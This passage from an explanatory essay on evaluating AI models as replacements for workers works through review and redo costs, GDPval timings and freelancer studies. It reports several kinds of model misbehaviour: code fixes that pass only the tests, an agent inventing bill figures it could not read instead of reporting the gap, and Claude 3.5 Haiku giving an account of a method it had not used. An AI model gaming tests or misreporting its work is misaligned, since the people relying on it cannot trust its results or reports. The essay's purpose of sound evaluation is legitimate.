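A hypothetical example shows how these gaps affect a claim about replacing labour. A company has 100 programming tasks that would each take a person four hours, or 400 hours in total. A model attempts them all and passes the automated tests on 60. Reviewers spend half an hour on each of those 60 changes. They reject six that work only on the tests and 24 for other reasons, which leaves 30 usable changes. People then do the other 70 tasks from the beginning.

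| What happens to the model's work | Tasks | Hours spent checking | Hours spent redoing | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, and the reviewer accepts it | 30 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Passes with a fix that works only on the tests | 6 | 3 | 24 | 27 |
| Passes, but the reviewer rejects it for another reason | 24 | 12 | 96 | 108 |
| Fails the tests | 40 | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| All tasks | 100 | 30 | 280 | 310 |

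The company saves 90 of its 400 hours, or 22.5%. Someone who read only the test score might have expected it to save 60%.

The general formula is short. If u is the share of tasks with usable results, p the share that somebody checks, c the time for one check and h the time a person needs for the task, then:

share of hours saved = u − p × c/h

The saving here is 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.5/4, or 0.225. It would be zero if each check took two hours instead of half an hour, and programmers may well need two hours to understand a complicated change that someone else wrote.

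The result also depends on what happens to rejected work. If people could repair each of the 24 rejected changes in two hours, the company would save another 48 hours, and the total saving would rise to 34.5%. If the company measured only hours, a careless reviewer who accepted the six false fixes would appear to save it 24 more, but the faults would reach its customers.

Patwardhan and colleagues did a similar calculation with real times. A GDPval task took an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's work took 109. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as the expert. But if the expert has to review everything, and redo the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5's work isn't better than a person's, the average task takes about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. With GPT-4o, whose work was better only 12.5% of the time, the same procedure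 would take longer than working without the model.

On these figures, reviewing a model's work takes about 28% as long as doing the task, so the model has to beat the expert in about 28% of cases before it saves any time. This calculation somewhat underestimates the models, because experts may find work usable even if it is slightly worse than their own, and they get quicker at reviewing with practice.

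It also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables to be catastrophic, for example because they insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. That is at most about 2% of all its work. The same procedure saves about $54 per task in wages, so if reviewers missed every catastrophic mistake, an average cost of about $3,000 per mistake would cancel the saving. A mistake in a shop's newsletter is unlikely to cost that much, but a wrong diagnosis could easily cost a hospital far more.

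Checking a model's work can take longest when people hand over a whole task. In Wang and colleagues' study, freelancers who used AI for a single step worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, while those who had it do the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the result. But only about 12 of the 48 freelancers used AI, and about three of those handed over the whole task, so the slowdown could easily be due to chance.

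### What to test before claiming that a model can replace a worker

An evaluator should first ask whether the people who would pay for the work accept it. These buyers should judge it alongside some human work, without knowing who did which, because they don't accept everything that people produce either. It also helps if they use the work, since a client who opens a 3D model or a maintainer who has to work on the code will notice faults that someone reading a summary would miss.

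The evaluator should next measure how reliable the model is when the work varies in ways that happen in the job, such as a missing file, a vague request or a customer who changes his mind halfway through. The evaluator should also record whether the model asks for help when it can't do something, separately from whether it succeeds. If the agent that couldn't read the bills had reported the problem, someone could have typed in the figures in a few minutes. Because it invented them, someone would have had to check every bill, or the accounts would have been wrong.

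The evaluator also has to count the time spent checking, redoing and repairing the model's work. If the employer could reorganise the work to suit the model, the evaluator should test that arrangement too, because a model that fails alone may succeed with help. In one of Wang and colleagues' trials, after a person found the files that the Manus agent could not find, the agent did the analysis correctly and finished 68.7% faster than the person working alone.

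If a model does well on all of this, an employer has little reason to care whether it works as a person would. The exception is a job whose duties change too often for an evaluator to sample them in advance, as a general assistant's might.

Sometimes a buyer needs to be able to examine how a model reached its result, as well as the result itself. A bank may have to tell an applicant why it refused a loan, and an airline needs to know that a mechanic inspected each part, not only that the plane flew safely afterwards. The model doesn't always have to take the steps a person would. An auditor could follow the pupil who multiplied by halving and doubling as easily as the one who did long multiplication. But the recorded steps have to be the ones that produced the result. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would not meet this requirement, because it described a method the model hadn't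 used.

An agent can need to work more like a human when it works with people. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a person and an agent hand over whole steps, only the one doing a step needs to know how to use the tools for it. If they work on the same step together, they need tools that suit both. An agent that builds a set of slides entirely in code may produce a good file, but a colleague who knows only PowerPoint can't take over halfway through. For that team, the evaluator should test whether a person can continue the agent's unfinished work.
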